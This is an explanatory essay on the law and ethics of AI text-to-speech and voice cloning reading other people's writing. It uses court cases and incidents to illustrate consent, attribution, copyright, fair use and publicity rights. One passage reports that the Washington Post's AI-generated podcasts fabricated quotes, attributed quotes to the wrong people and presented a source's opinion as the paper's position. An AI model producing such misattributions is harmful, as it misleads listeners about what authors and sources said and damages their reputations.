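# Consent and attribution when AI reads other people's words aloud

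## Whose words, whose voice, and who is listening

Engineers developed text-to-speech software, which turns written text into spoken audio, for people who could not see print. Weber, in *From cloning romance authors to YouTube piracy, AI is transforming audiobooks*, dates the first automated system to a Japanese research laboratory in 1968 and IBM's first screen readers to the 1980s. The voices have since become hard to tell from human ones. In 2024, the Swedish audiobook platform Storytel reported that nine out of ten listeners in a test of its synthetic voices could not pick out the human narration. According to one 2025 survey, AI-narrated titles made up 23% of new audiobooks. The same tools can read out an essay, a forum post or a comment thread in a ready-made voice or a copy of a real person's voice.

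### The four parties

Four parties have a stake in a recording of AI reading someone's words aloud, and one person may fill several of these roles. The *author* is whoever wrote the words, including the writer of a forum comment or social media post. The *speaker* is the real person whose voice the audio copies or resembles. The *producer* makes and publishes the audio. The *listener* hears it, often without the written original in front of them.

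An author can lose income, reputation and control of the work when AI reads a book aloud without permission. In January 2026 Shaun Rein, an American business author living in Shanghai, found seven podcast-style YouTube videos in which a copy of his voice read material from his book *The Split*. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1380*, the videos drew more than 200,000 streams in a week, and neither Rein nor his publisher had given permission. In The Bookseller's *Author Shaun Rein's voice 'cloned with AI' to read book* (2026), Rein asked why anybody would buy the audiobook when they could hear it free in his voice. His agent, Chris Newson, worried more about what a stranger might make the voice say next: "Book sales is one thing, but losing credibility is another."

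Rein was both author and speaker. For people who are only speakers, *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (Sharma, Zhou and Berisha, 2025) gives the best account of the losses, based on interviews with 20 professional voice actors. Their voices earn them a living and also identify them, much as a fingerprint does. The actors feared losing work to copies of their voices and hearing those copies in erotic content, political messages or fraud. They also could not track a recording after delivering it. Twenty interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and professionals at least have contracts to argue over. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) concluded that realistic copies can harm anyone, however obscure the person.

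The producer risks legal claims, removal of the audio and loss of the audience's trust. Listeners can be misled about who is talking or what an author thinks, but they also lose something if nobody makes the audio. Weber surveyed more than 500 Australian audiobook listeners and found that about 17% had knowingly listened to an AI-narrated book, and that the rate was higher among people with vision impairments and other disabilities. Human narrators will only ever record a fraction of what gets published, and hardly any record forum comments.

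### How the software reads, and how it copies a voice

Most systems begin by rewriting the text into the words a person would say. For example, "Dr." has to become "doctor" or "drive", and "$1,200" has to become a spoken amount. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026), in *Alania-2*, measured the effect of this step in their Turkish system. They used 96 test sentences containing digits and checked whether every critical part, such as an amount or a date, was preserved when the sentence was read aloud and transcribed again. With the rewriting, 86 sentences passed, compared with none without it. This is partly because they had trained their model on rewritten text, and a larger model did far better with raw text.

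Next, a neural network that has learned from many thousands of hours of speech predicts the sound, a small piece at a time. Some networks predict a mel spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. The chart used in *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (Guan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) has about 94 slices per second. Other networks predict numerical codes. One version of the system described in *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 codes for each 80 milliseconds of speech, the first for what the voice is saying and the other fifteen for acoustic detail. A final component, often called a vocoder, converts the chart or the codes into audio.

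The network also predicts the rhythm and emphasis. The author doesn't choose them, so a sentence meant ironically may sound sincere.

A *stock voice* is a ready-made synthetic voice that a service offers to all its users and does not present as any named person. It may correspond to no real person. Saygili and colleagues, for example, designed their system's two built-in voices artificially and chose them in a blind comparison of twelve candidates. A stock voice may also be based on a real person's voice. The voice actor Bev Standing sued TikTok over the use of her voice in the app's text-to-speech feature. In *Not My Voice!*, Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024) call this kind of case "identity hijack", because the company wants the qualities of the voice and does not care whose it is.

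A *voice clone* is a synthetic voice built from recordings of a particular person to sound like them. The process is the same as before, with a sample of the person's speech as an extra input. Hu and colleagues describe two ways of using the sample. The software can reduce the recording to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that characterises the voice, and use it to guide the prediction. Or it can take the recording and its transcript and continue in the same manner, which preserves more of the person's rhythm and intonation. Their system needs three seconds of speech. Saygili and colleagues got the best results from 20 to 30 seconds, and an even closer likeness by training a small add-on to the model for about two minutes.

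These tools are not rare. Guan and colleagues compare their model with nearly twenty others that can imitate a voice absent from their training data, and Hu and colleagues released theirs for anyone to download under an open licence. A public interview or conference talk provides more than enough recorded speech to imitate someone's voice without their knowledge.

Both kinds of voice get some words wrong. Hu and colleagues had several systems read 100 texts of 200 to 2,000 words and then transcribed the results by machine. In English, their own two models got roughly 1% to 3% of words wrong, and two competing systems about 7%. Even a 1% error rate means 20 wrong words in a 2,000-word essay, although some of those errors come from the transcription. The number of errors also depends on the cloning method. Saygili and colleagues' model skipped 21.9% of words when it continued from the sample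 recording, but 1.7% when it used the sample only as a guide to the voice. If a skipped word is "not", the author seems to say the opposite of what they wrote.

### Four cases

Almost everything a producer has to decide depends on which of the following the audio contains.

| What the audio contains | Whose permission is at stake | What listeners may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real words in a stock voice | The author's | Who wrote which passage |
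| Real words in the author's cloned voice | The author's, for the words and for the voice | Whether the author recorded it |
| A summary or invented dialogue based on someone's text | The author's, if it follows the text closely enough | What the author wrote |
| Invented words in a real person's cloned voice | The speaker's | Whether the speaker ever said it |

Usually, AI reads a person's real words in a stock voice. *The New Yorker* publishes its long articles this way. According to Tani (2025), in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, the magazine's editor, David Remnick, said readers had largely embraced them. The Nonlinear Library, a podcast feed, does the same with forum posts. Pirates do it too. Weber mentions an unauthorised reading of John Grisham's *The Widow* with more than 80,000 views on YouTube.

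The Rein videos belong mostly to the second row of the table, as does a political advertisement that used a copy of the Texas politician James Talarico's voice to read out his old posts. Summaries and invented dialogue come from tools such as Google's NotebookLM, which turns a document into a podcast-style conversation.

A cloned voice can speak words the person never said without any fraud. The audiobook company Bolinda has an agreement with the estate of the romance novelist Barbara Cartland, who died in 2000, to open and close her audiobooks in a clone of her voice, while human narrators read the novels. Some fans still called the plan "creepy".

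One common arrangement fits more than one category in the table. The Swedish actor Stefan Sauk has licensed his voice to Storytel, whose listeners can have a clone of it read other people's books. For the author, this is the same as using a stock voice, but the producer also needs Sauk's permission.

### Consent and attribution

Consent concerns whether the producer may make and publish the audio, and attribution concerns whether listeners learn who wrote the words and whose voice they are hearing. The incidents show that producers need both permission and a credit, although they tend to treat one as a substitute for the other.

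In December 2025 *The Washington Post* launched a feature that turned its own journalism into personalised podcasts with synthetic hosts. Consent was hardly an issue, since the newspaper was adapting its own articles, but attribution failed badly. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, reported that between 68% and 84% of scripts failed the newspaper's checks in three rounds of testing before the launch. Testers were told to fail a script when in doubt, so those figures overstate the number of serious faults. But four staff members described errors in the podcasts themselves, including fabricated quotes, quotes attributed to the wrong person and a source's opinion presented as the newspaper's position.

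Rein's case was nearly the reverse. By his own estimate, 95% of the text was his, and people who knew him wrote to compliment him on the podcast. They recognized his words and his voice, and their only mistake was thinking he had made the recording. Rein also told The Bookseller that sales of his books on Amazon had gone up. None of that amounts to permission, and it was still up to Rein and his publisher to decide whether the videos should exist.

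Consent and attribution can fail together. In *They stole my voice with AI*, Geerling describes promotional tutorials from the electronics company Elecrow with narration that sounded like him. He makes videos on similar subjects and had once reviewed an Elecrow product, so he guessed that some viewers thought he had agreed to do the voice-over. He is fairly sure the company cloned his voice from his videos but concedes he may not be able to prove it. Without that proof, the voice is a *soundalike*, a voice that resembles a real person's but hasn't been shown to come from that person's recordings.

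Consent also has to match the use. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), a research paper whose experiments involved cloned voices, cautions that a licence to use a recording is not necessarily consent to generate new sentences in the speaker's voice. The researchers had licences for the recordings but no specific consent from the speakers, so they restricted the synthetic audio to approved, non-commercial research.

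*Copyright* is an author's exclusive right, for a limited time, to copy, perform and adapt a work and to license others to do so. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, authors from one member country are protected in the others without having to register or complete any other formality. The treaty text, published by WIPO (the United Nations agency for intellectual property), covers "books, pamphlets and other writings", and a forum comment can qualify if it is original enough. The *moral right to be named* is the author's right to claim authorship of a work. Under the treaty, authors keep this right even after selling the copyright. US law gives writers no general right of this sort.

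Copyright protects only particular recordings of a voice, not the voice itself. The *right of publicity*, found mainly in US state law, partly fills this gap by letting people control commercial use of their name, image or voice. Copyright and publicity rights bear mainly on consent, and the moral right bears on attribution. The law of *defamation*, the publication of a false statement about someone that damages their reputation, becomes relevant when a wrong attribution does someone real damage. The U.S. Copyright Office reviewed the American rules, judged that they left too many people without a remedy, and recommended a new federal law on realistic digital copies of a person.

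### A podcast of an essay and its comments

Suppose a producer runs a weekly podcast. In each episode, one stock voice reads out an essay from a public forum and then the ten comments with the most votes. One commenter quotes a sentence that a third person wrote elsewhere, in order to disagree with it.

Each episode has eleven authors, some of them known only by a pseudonym, and an outsider who never posted in the discussion. Over a year that comes to 572 pieces of writing, not counting quotations. The essayist may be delighted to have an audio edition, but a commenter who wrote three quick lines for people who had just read the essay may not welcome one.

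On the page, each comment appears under a name, and quotation marks show which words are borrowed. When a single voice reads straight through, both are lost unless the producer restores them. Without them, listeners will take a quoted sentence for the commenter's own opinion. The *Post*'s podcasts made this mistake with the paper's sources.

The producer could move the same show into any other row of the table within an afternoon. They might clone the essayist's voice from a conference talk and use it to read the essay. To save time, they might replace the ten comments with a two-minute chat between synthetic hosts. Or the cloned voice might answer the top comment with a reply the essayist never wrote.

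## Permission to read the words aloud

Publishing an episode of the forum podcast can involve copying a work, adapting it, distributing copies to the public and performing it in public. In the United States, section 106 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* reserves these four acts for the copyright owner.

### The rights a recording touches

Saving a synthetic reading as an audio file copies the text, because a copy can take the form of sound. The reading may also be an adaptation, or *derivative work*, since the statute's examples of these include sound recordings. Offering the file for download distributes it, and streaming it performs the text in public. The House committee that reported on the 1976 Copyright Act wrote that performing includes reading a literary work aloud, with or without a machine. A transmission to the public counts as a public performance even if people receive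 it separately and at different times. The Act also dropped an older rule that limited the performance right to for-profit uses, so making a podcast free doesn't remove the need for permission.

Publishers and agents also talk about "audio rights". A copyright owner can divide their rights as finely as they like and sell each piece to a different buyer, and audio rights are one such piece, though the Act has no right by that name. A novelist may have sold print and e-book rights to a publisher and kept the audio rights or sold them to an audiobook company.

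### Why a public post is not a licence

In *Text-to-speechifying the EA Forum*, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum worked out that converting all its posts to audio would cost about $12 a month, but worried mainly about permission. One reader replied that anything on the web was probably free to use non-commercially, and that converting text to speech was just another way of reading it. Another saw no legal difference between writing posted online and writing published on paper, and objected to republishing either without consent.

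The second reader was right about the law. As The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, explains, copyright is presumed to cover almost anything a person writes, including blog posts and nearly any email. The main exceptions are very short texts and texts that mostly copy someone else's.

A person who posts in public accepts some copying, since a browser has to copy a page to display it. Lawyers call this unspoken permission an *implied licence*, and it is limited. Parker concluded that neither an implied licence nor fair use consistently covers forwarding emails, which is much more routine than turning a post into a podcast.

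Some authors and sites give permission in advance through a Creative Commons licence, a standard public licence that may require credit, exclude commercial use or forbid adaptations. A site's terms of service may also contain a licence, but it often gives permission only to the site.

### The Kindle 2 dispute

In February 2009 Amazon released the Kindle 2, an e-book reader that could read books aloud in a synthetic voice. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, objected at once. Its executive director, Paul Aiken, told The Wall Street Journal, "They don't have the right to read a book out loud." Gizmodo's *Authors Guild Claims Kindle 2 Text-to-Speech Somehow Violates Copyright* reprinted the remark.

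In *The Kindle Swindle?*, the Guild's president, Blount (2009), complained that Amazon was selling an e-book and an audiobook as one product while paying only for the e-book. Audio rights were worth more, and authors generally sold them separately. The Guild told members in an alert, which appears in Writer Beware's *Authors Guild Alert on “Text to Speech” Function of Kindle 2* (2009), that audiobook sales had passed $1 billion in 2007. It considered the Kindle's voice only "serviceable" but expected the software to improve rapidly. Storytel's listening test suggests that this prediction was right.

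Amazon (2009) replied that the feature was legal because the Kindle made no copy, created no derivative work and gave no performance. The first claim was strong because a copy has to last for more than a moment, and the Kindle spoke the words without saving the sound.

The claim about derivative works is less certain. The Los Angeles Times editorial *The Authors Guild’s attack on the Kindle 2* argued that a derivative work has to be original and permanent, and that the Kindle's speech was neither. But the House committee had written that an improvised performance might infringe the adaptation right even if nobody recorded it. Most participants in *Kindle 2 can read books aloud* (2009), a discussion among law scholars, saw no infringement. One thought some judges might find it if the device could repeat the same reading on demand and so replace audiobook sales.

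Amazon's last claim was wrong as worded, because a machine that reads a book aloud does perform it under the committee's definition. But copyright owners control only public performances, and a person listening to a Kindle at home is not giving one. The National Federation of the Blind (2009) made the better argument that reading aloud in private never infringes copyright, whether a person or a machine does it.

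No court had to choose between these positions. On 27 February Amazon announced that authors and publishers could switch the feature off for any title. In the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon lets publishers disable Kindle 2’s read-aloud feature* (2009), copyright lawyer Ben Sheffner called the copyright claims "speculative at best" and said he thought Amazon wanted to stay on good terms with authors. The Guild took no further action but, according to *Amazon Backtracks on Kindle Voice Feature*, warned that the issue was not settled for good.

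Curtis (2009) reported in *Big Turnoff* that Random House then used the switch to turn text-to-speech off for all its Kindle 2 books. Hachette allowed it for the vast majority of its titles and withheld it mainly from those in its own audiobook programme, according to Authorlink's *Hachette Supports Amazon Text-to-Speech* (2009).

Most of the harm fell on blind readers. *Fighting for the Right to Read* (Frye, 2009) describes a protest of more than 200 people outside the Guild's New York office that April. At the time, Amazon offered over 260,000 Kindle books, while libraries for the blind generally offered 50,000 to 60,000. The Guild suggested that people with disabilities could register for a code to unlock the feature, and later raised the possibility of charging extra for speech-enabled e-books. The protesters refused to prove a disability or pay more to read a book they had already bought.

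Blount replied, as quoted in ArtsJournal's *Read Aloud, Kindle — But Pay Authors For The Privilege*, that the law had long provided free audio for blind people, but Amazon shouldn't be able to offer the same service to everyone without involving the copyright holders. That defends the Guild's income but doesn't address the complaint about having to register.

### A reading tool and a published recording

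The Kindle read a book to the person who had bought it and kept no recording. A podcast producer makes a recording and sends it to anyone who wants it, including people who have never visited the page where the text appeared. Because there is a saved copy and a public audience, the producer can't rely on Amazon's best arguments. Even the Guild's opponents distinguished private from public use. The National Federation of the Blind defended "private rather than public listening", and the model resolution that Frye reprints defends buyers only if they don't reproduce a book for general circulation.

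Some services fall in between. An app may generate speech when a user pastes in a link, then store the file and play it to the next person who pastes the same link. The first playback resembles the Kindle's, but playing the stored file to someone else is closer to publishing. The service may be performing publicly even if it sends each user a separate stream. In *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a company performed publicly when it sent individual streams of broadcast television to its subscribers, although the Court distinguished services for people who already own or possess the work.

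### WordStream

In December 2024, fan fiction writers found their stories on WordStream, a site that presented itself as the "Netflix of audiobooks". Fansplaining's *The Endless Appetite for Fanfiction*, by a journalist who covers fan fiction, reports that the site had taken popular stories from the Archive of Our Own, a non-profit fan fiction library, and reposted them with AI-generated audio, covers and summaries. The site was a project of Cliff Weitzman, chief executive of the text-to-speech company Speechify. The number of stories is uncertain. It is in the hundreds according to atitagain's *Hundred of Fics Stolen by A.I. Scraper for Profit*, and in the thousands according to Fanlore's *Theft of Fanfiction Perpetrated by Cliff Weitzman, WordStream, Speechify*, a fan-run wiki page that sides with the writers. Much of the detail comes from Easter Kingston, a writer whose stories were on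 the site.

Weitzman defended the project by citing his dyslexia. According to Kingston, Weitzman also said he planned a system for tipping the authors and offered to remove the work of any author who emailed him with a valid claim.

In US law, the Chafee Amendment lets "authorized entities" make accessible copies without permission, but only for the exclusive use of people with disabilities (Tushnet, 2014). WordStream, by contrast, was a for-profit site open to anyone. Readers who needed audio also had other ways to get it. One fan quoted by Fanlore already listened to stories through a phone's built-in read-aloud function, and one of the affected authors had recorded her own stories. Tipping an author afterwards is not the same as asking for permission.

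The fan fiction category disappeared within hours of the outcry. Kingston believed that the site had hidden the stories without deleting them, because people could still reach them through the app. Some fans wanted to sue, but others feared that a lawsuit could lead judges to rule on fan fiction itself, which borrows characters from other people's books and films.

### Fair use

US law permits some copying without the owner's consent as *fair use*. Courts weigh four factors together: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. In the example podcast, these factors support different conclusions about the essay, the comments and the quoted sentence.

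A reading of the full essay is the hardest to defend. The best guide on the question of purpose is the Second Circuit's *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024), about a non-profit library that scanned whole books and lent out the digital copies. Venable (2024) quotes the court's view that "changing the medium of a work" is a derivative use, not a transformative one, which would give the work a new purpose. The library lost even though, as JD Supra's *Even Free Libraries Come With a Cost* notes, the court considered its use non-commercial. An audio edition likewise gives people the same essay in another medium. The defense is weaker still because the producer takes the whole essay, and an essay is usually more creative than a list of facts.

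The market factor is more open to argument. Podnews' *How to know when you can depend on 'fair use'* suggests asking whether a listener could say they no longer need to buy the original. Nobody buys a free forum post, so the producer may do little financial harm. But courts also consider potential markets, and the essayist might want to record an audio edition or license one. The law is unsettled on how much weight a court would give that possibility when the author has never tried to earn money from the essay.

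Accessibility affects whether permission is needed only when a service is restricted to people with print disabilities, unlike a public podcast. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014), an appeals court allowed a university library project to give patrons with certified print disabilities the full text of its books, including for text-to-speech. The use was not transformative, but the court accepted its purpose and found the market for accessible books insignificant.

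Copyright doesn't protect some short comments. In 2007 a lawyer named Kenneth Stern asked a mailing list whether anyone had had billing problems with an accounting firm. Another member forwarded the 23-word question, and Stern sued. In *Stern v. Does* (2011), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California held that the sentence was a factual question and showed no creativity. Its length didn't decide the matter, since the opening stanza of "Jabberwocky" also has 23 words. The judge added that Stern would have had a much stronger case with one of the longer versions he had considered, in which he picked out evidence of overbilling. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the result in *Kenneth Stern v. Robert Weinstein* (2013), but that decision is not binding precedent.

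A three-line comment that gives a reason or makes a joke will usually be original enough for copyright, so the producer has to rely on fair use or ask permission. In Stern's case, the trial judge also found that forwarding the post was fair use, partly because the purpose was to alert the accounting firm to the post, not to pass on its message. This reasoning is less helpful to a podcast, which reads comments aloud for their content, and the appeals court didn't rule on fair use.

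Internet Cases' *Teacher's X repost was fair use and not copyright infringement* describes a case that helps the producer more. The teacher had reposted a short motivational passage from a personal account without adding any commentary. A weekly show that carries advertising and reads ten comments in full is less like that repost. Still, hardly anyone sells recordings of comments, so a court could reasonably go either way.

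A commenter who quotes one sentence to disagree with it has a strong fair use claim. The Copyright Act names criticism and comment as examples of fair use, the quotation is short, and the reply doesn't replace the original. The producer has to justify the podcast separately, but can point to the same critical purpose if the episode includes the reply.

Sometimes this defence covers a whole text. The *Stern* judge described an earlier case, *Belmore v. City Pages*, in which a publisher reprinted an entire 677-word parable with about 202 words of commentary. The court accepted that readers needed the full parable to understand the criticism. A producer who cuts the commenter's reply to save time can't make this argument. The commenter's permission isn't a substitute for the defence, because the commenter doesn't own the quoted words.

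### The UK and the EU

UK law has no general fair use defence. Its nearest equivalent, *fair dealing*, covers only listed purposes such as criticism, quotation and news reporting, and usually requires acknowledging the author. EU countries also work from a list of exceptions. A short quotation read out with a reply will often qualify, but reading out a whole essay for the general public's convenience will not.

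In *Renckhoff* (2018), a pupil downloaded a photograph from a travel site for a presentation, which the school then posted on its own site. The EU's Court of Justice held that the school needed the photographer's permission even though the travel site had placed no restriction on viewing the picture.

Moral rights add duties that may still apply when you have a licence to copy. In the UK, a writer who has formally asserted the right to be named can generally insist on a credit when someone publishes a recording of the work. Writers can also object to *derogatory treatment*, which means adding to, cutting or altering a work in a way that harms their honour or reputation. A word-for-word reading in an unsuitable voice may not qualify, because it changes none of the text. A two-minute summary that reverses an essay's argument is more likely to qualify. Writers can waive these rights in writing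 under UK law, but not under French law.

### When the text is a book

A book's author may not be able to give permission. An author who has sold exclusive audio rights to an audiobook company, for example, can't then authorise a podcast of the same book. Sheffner pointed out during the Kindle dispute that book contracts vary dramatically, so the producer needs to know what the contract for that book grants.

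If an author's contract grants audio rights and doesn't mention AI, the publisher may argue that it can choose a synthetic narrator. The Authors Guild now offers a model audiobook clause that bars the publisher from using an AI narrator without the author's prior written consent. The clause binds a publisher only if it is in the signed contract, and many older contracts have nothing like it. The Authors Guild's *Copyright & AI* (2026), a joint event with the National Association of Voice Actors, also invited authors and narrators to discuss how they could work together on these questions.

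### Questions for the producer

1. **Will anyone else hear the audio?** Someone using a reading tool to listen privately to a text they have lawful access to can usually stop here.
2. **Does copyright cover the text?** It may have expired, or the text may be a bare factual question like Stern's. If in doubt, assume that it does.
3. **Who controls the audio rights?** Check whether the author has sold them to a publisher or audiobook company. In the example podcast, each commenter has to be considered separately from the essayist.
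4. **Is there already a licence?** Read its conditions on credit, commercial use and adaptation, and check that it covers people other than the site's operator.
5. **If there isn't, what exactly should the request cover?** Name the text, the places where the audio will appear, any cuts or summaries, and whether the show makes money. Keep the reply.
6. **Does the text quote anyone else?** Keep each quotation with the discussion that justifies it, or get permission from its owner.
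7. **If the plan depends on fair use, what does the audio add?** Commentary on selected passages is easier to defend than a complete reading. Outside the US, find a specific exception that fits.
8. **Does the author have moral rights where the audio will be available?** Credit the author by the name or pseudonym they used, and get their approval for any summary or substantial cut.

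## Whose voice it is: rulings on clones and soundalikes

An essayist's consent to an audio edition does not include consent to have it read in a copy of their own voice. Copyright doesn't cover a voice as such, so people who object to a clone or a soundalike have had to rely on the right of publicity, contracts, consumer protection law and, in some countries, a general right of personality. Courts disagree about who qualifies for protection, and a rule that protects a famous singer may not protect someone whose voice only their friends would recognise.

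### Midler and Waits

The main American rule is older than voice cloning. In 1985 an advertising agency working for Ford asked whether Bette Midler would sing in a car commercial, and her agent refused. The agency had a licence for the song, so it hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backing singers, and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record. People who heard the commercial told both women they had thought the singer was Midler.

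In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a company can't deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. The ruling relied on California's common law, which is made by judges. California's publicity statute didn't help Midler because it covers the use of a person's own voice, and the voice in the commercial belonged to Ula Hedwig, the singer hired to imitate her.

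The same court applied the rule again in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992). Tom Waits refuses on principle to do commercials. Frito-Lay's agency hired a musician who had performed Waits's songs for years to sing in a radio advertisement for corn chips. A lawyer warned the agency that it risked being sued, but it went ahead. A jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation, and the appeals court upheld both.

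To win under this rule, a speaker has to show that the voice is distinctive and widely known, and that the defendant deliberately imitated it for a commercial purpose. Frito-Lay wanted the jury to be told that a singer known only to fans of one kind of music is not widely known. The court disagreed because that would exclude many popular singers who are not stars. A YouTube presenter like Geerling, with a large but specialised audience, could therefore argue that his voice is widely known. Frito-Lay also said it had borrowed only a musical style, which anyone may do, but the court was satisfied that the jury had based its verdict on the voice.

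### Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York. Clients using pseudonyms hired them on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work. Lehrman asked for a guarantee about how his recordings would be used, and the client told him they were for "research purposes only". Sage's client told her that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements and would stay inside the company. Lehrman earned $1,200 and Sage earned $400. The clients were employees or founders of Lovo, a text-to-speech company, according to Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami in *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning*.

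The two actors later heard a podcast whose synthetic narrator sounded identical to Lehrman. Lovo was offering this voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow", and a clone of Sage's as "Sally Coleman". They sued, and on 10 July 2025 Paul Oetken, a federal judge in New York, ruled on Lovo's request to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' account is true and asks whether the law would give them a remedy, so the ruling doesn't establish what Lovo did.

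The trademark claims failed. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, forbids a business from falsely suggesting that someone is associated with its products. Judge Oetken accepted that a voice could in principle work like a trademark, as a celebrity's image does in an endorsement. But customers pay Lehrman and Sage for the narration itself, so their voices were the product rather than a sign of who was associated with it. Tushnet notes in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* ("ROP" is the right of publicity) that the judge also worried about a newcomer to the profession who happened to sound like one of the plaintiffs. Trademark law can penalise confusing similarity even without copying, so protecting the plaintiffs' voices as trademarks might have kept the newcomer from working.

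Most of the copyright claims failed too. The copyright in a sound recording covers only the recorded sounds, and a clone produces new ones, however close the likeness. One claim survived because Lovo had allegedly played Sage's real recording to investors and used it in marketing. Judge Oetken dismissed the actors' claim that Lovo had infringed copyright by training its model on their recordings, because the complaint didn't explain what training involves or which right it infringed, but he allowed them to amend it.

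The claims under New York law did better. Sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law forbid using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that because a 2021 amendment covered digital replicas of dead performers, living people must have no such protection. The judge thought the opposite was more likely, because courts had already held that the older law covered replicas of the living. The invented names did not help Lovo either, since anyone could then escape the law by renaming the voice. These claims have a one-year time limit, but Lovo was arguably using the voices afresh each time its software generated a clip.

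Two other kinds of claim survived. Lovo's messages on Fiverr could form a binding contract even though the senders used screen names, so breaking the promise about research could be a breach of contract. New York's consumer protection laws could also apply because Lovo told subscribers that its voices came with full commercial rights. If Lovo didn't have those rights, Levi and colleagues explain, subscribers got something worth less than what they had paid for, and the actors lost work to a product that looked legal.

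Judge Oetken added that Lovo's customers could also be liable under the Civil Rights Law, which matters to any producer who rents a stock voice. Tushnet thinks this goes too far unless a customer uses the voice in its own advertising or trade. New York's right is narrower than that of many other states, and it doesn't cover news or matters of public interest. Lovo hadn't raised those defences, so the judge didn't need to consider them. The producer of a podcast that discusses public affairs would raise them.

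No trial has tested the actors' account. Lovo went bankrupt in 2026, which put the lawsuit on hold. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing normally pauses claims against a company and leaves the people suing it to compete with its other creditors for payment.

### Greene v. Google

Lehrman and Sage could show that Lovo had their recordings. David Greene, who hosted the American radio programme *Morning Edition* for nearly a decade, has to make his case against Google without such evidence. He believes that the male host in Google's NotebookLM imitates him, and his *Complaint* (2026), filed in a California state court in January, alleges that the host has his tone, cadence and mannerisms. Google never presented the host as Greene, but journalists and users noticed the resemblance, and a reviewer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, wrote that the voice "sounded eerily like" him.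 Greene also cites a review that compared NotebookLM's podcasts to a "typical NPR explainer", but this helps him less because it describes the manner of a whole radio network.

Google says the voice is based on a paid professional actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*. Even if this is true, it may not fully answer Greene's claim. Ula Hedwig was also a paid professional, and Ford's agency was in the wrong because it had told her to imitate Midler. The casting notes, the instructions to the actor and any internal messages about Greene could therefore matter more than whether Google used an actor.

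Greene's technical evidence comes from an unnamed company that sells deepfake-detection software. The company compared the NotebookLM host with recordings of Greene and reported a confidence rating of 53% to 60% that Google had trained the model on his voice. The scale runs from −100% to 100%, so the rating is not a probability. The company treats anything above 50% as relatively high evidence that two samples come from the same speaker. It also compared the host with other presenters from Greene's network and found little or no similarity, which suggests the software wasn't merely recognising a public radio style.

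A high score means that two voices are similar by the company's own measure, but it doesn't establish whether the similarity comes from Greene's recordings, an actor told to sound like him, or an actor who naturally does. Comparing the actor's ordinary speaking voice with both voices would help, but Greene reports no such test.

Which law applies may depend on how Google made the voice. Greene has sued under both California's publicity statute and the common law. If Google trained the voice on his recordings, he can argue that it used his own voice, as the statute requires. If it hired an imitator, the *Midler* ruling is an obstacle to the statutory claim, and he would need the common law rule. This may be why Greene also alleges that Google deliberately made the host sound like him "regardless of the precise technical means used".

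In March 2026 Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copying Greene's broadcasts. Federal copyright law overrides state claims that only restate a copyright claim, so the argument would have left Greene with little had it succeeded. Judge Charles Breyer rejected it in July. In the *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), he wrote that Greene's claims concern what NotebookLM produces, not the material that went into it, and that any copying was only a means of taking the voice.

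Google relied on an earlier case in which a record company had sampled a singer's recording and copyright law overrode the singer's claim. Judge Breyer distinguished that case because a recording can contain a whole performance but not a whole voice, since the person can always say something else. Google also argued that *Midler* involved a human mimic. The judge replied that *Midler* was about imitation in general, and described Greene's claims as "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor".

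Under the order's distinction, a producer who plays a clip from an essayist's conference talk mainly faces copyright questions about the recording, while one who uses the talk to make a clone that reads the essay mainly faces questions about the essayist's voice. Permission from the conference organiser, who may own the recording, would settle only the copyright questions.

Back in state court, Google filed a demurrer, an argument that the plaintiff would have no valid claim even if every alleged fact were true. The judge overruled it, as *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reported on 29 October. Greene's case can proceed, but he still has to prove that the likeness is deliberate.

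A music case may do more to clarify the line between a style and a person. Musicians are suing Suno, a music generator, because users can type in an artist's name and get songs that evoke that artist. Suno replies that the names are shorthand for genres and that nobody owns a style. The judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss on 25 November 2026, but for a procedural reason, according to *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026). The musicians had just replaced the complaint that Suno was attacking, so Suno can make the same arguments against the new one.

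### Narrators and training data

Narrators have also sued Google, Meta and other companies over the use of recordings of their voices to train speech models. These claims concern the input to the models, and they face a problem that Greene avoided. Copyright law governs complaints about copying recordings, and the right to sue belongs to whoever owns the recordings, which for an audiobook is often the publisher.

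Illinois law may avoid this problem. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get written consent before it collects a voiceprint, and it protects unknown people as well as famous ones. A speaker embedding, the list of numbers that some cloning software makes from a sample, looks much like a voiceprint. It is harder to argue that a company collects a voiceprint from each narrator when it trains a general model on thousands of voices.

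In 2024 the narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett sued the voice company ElevenLabs, alleging that it had built two of its stock voices, "Bella" and "Adam", from their audiobook recordings. The parties settled, so no court ruled on whether the narrators were right or how the law treats stock voices made this way.

### A Beijing narrator and a Berlin dubbing actor

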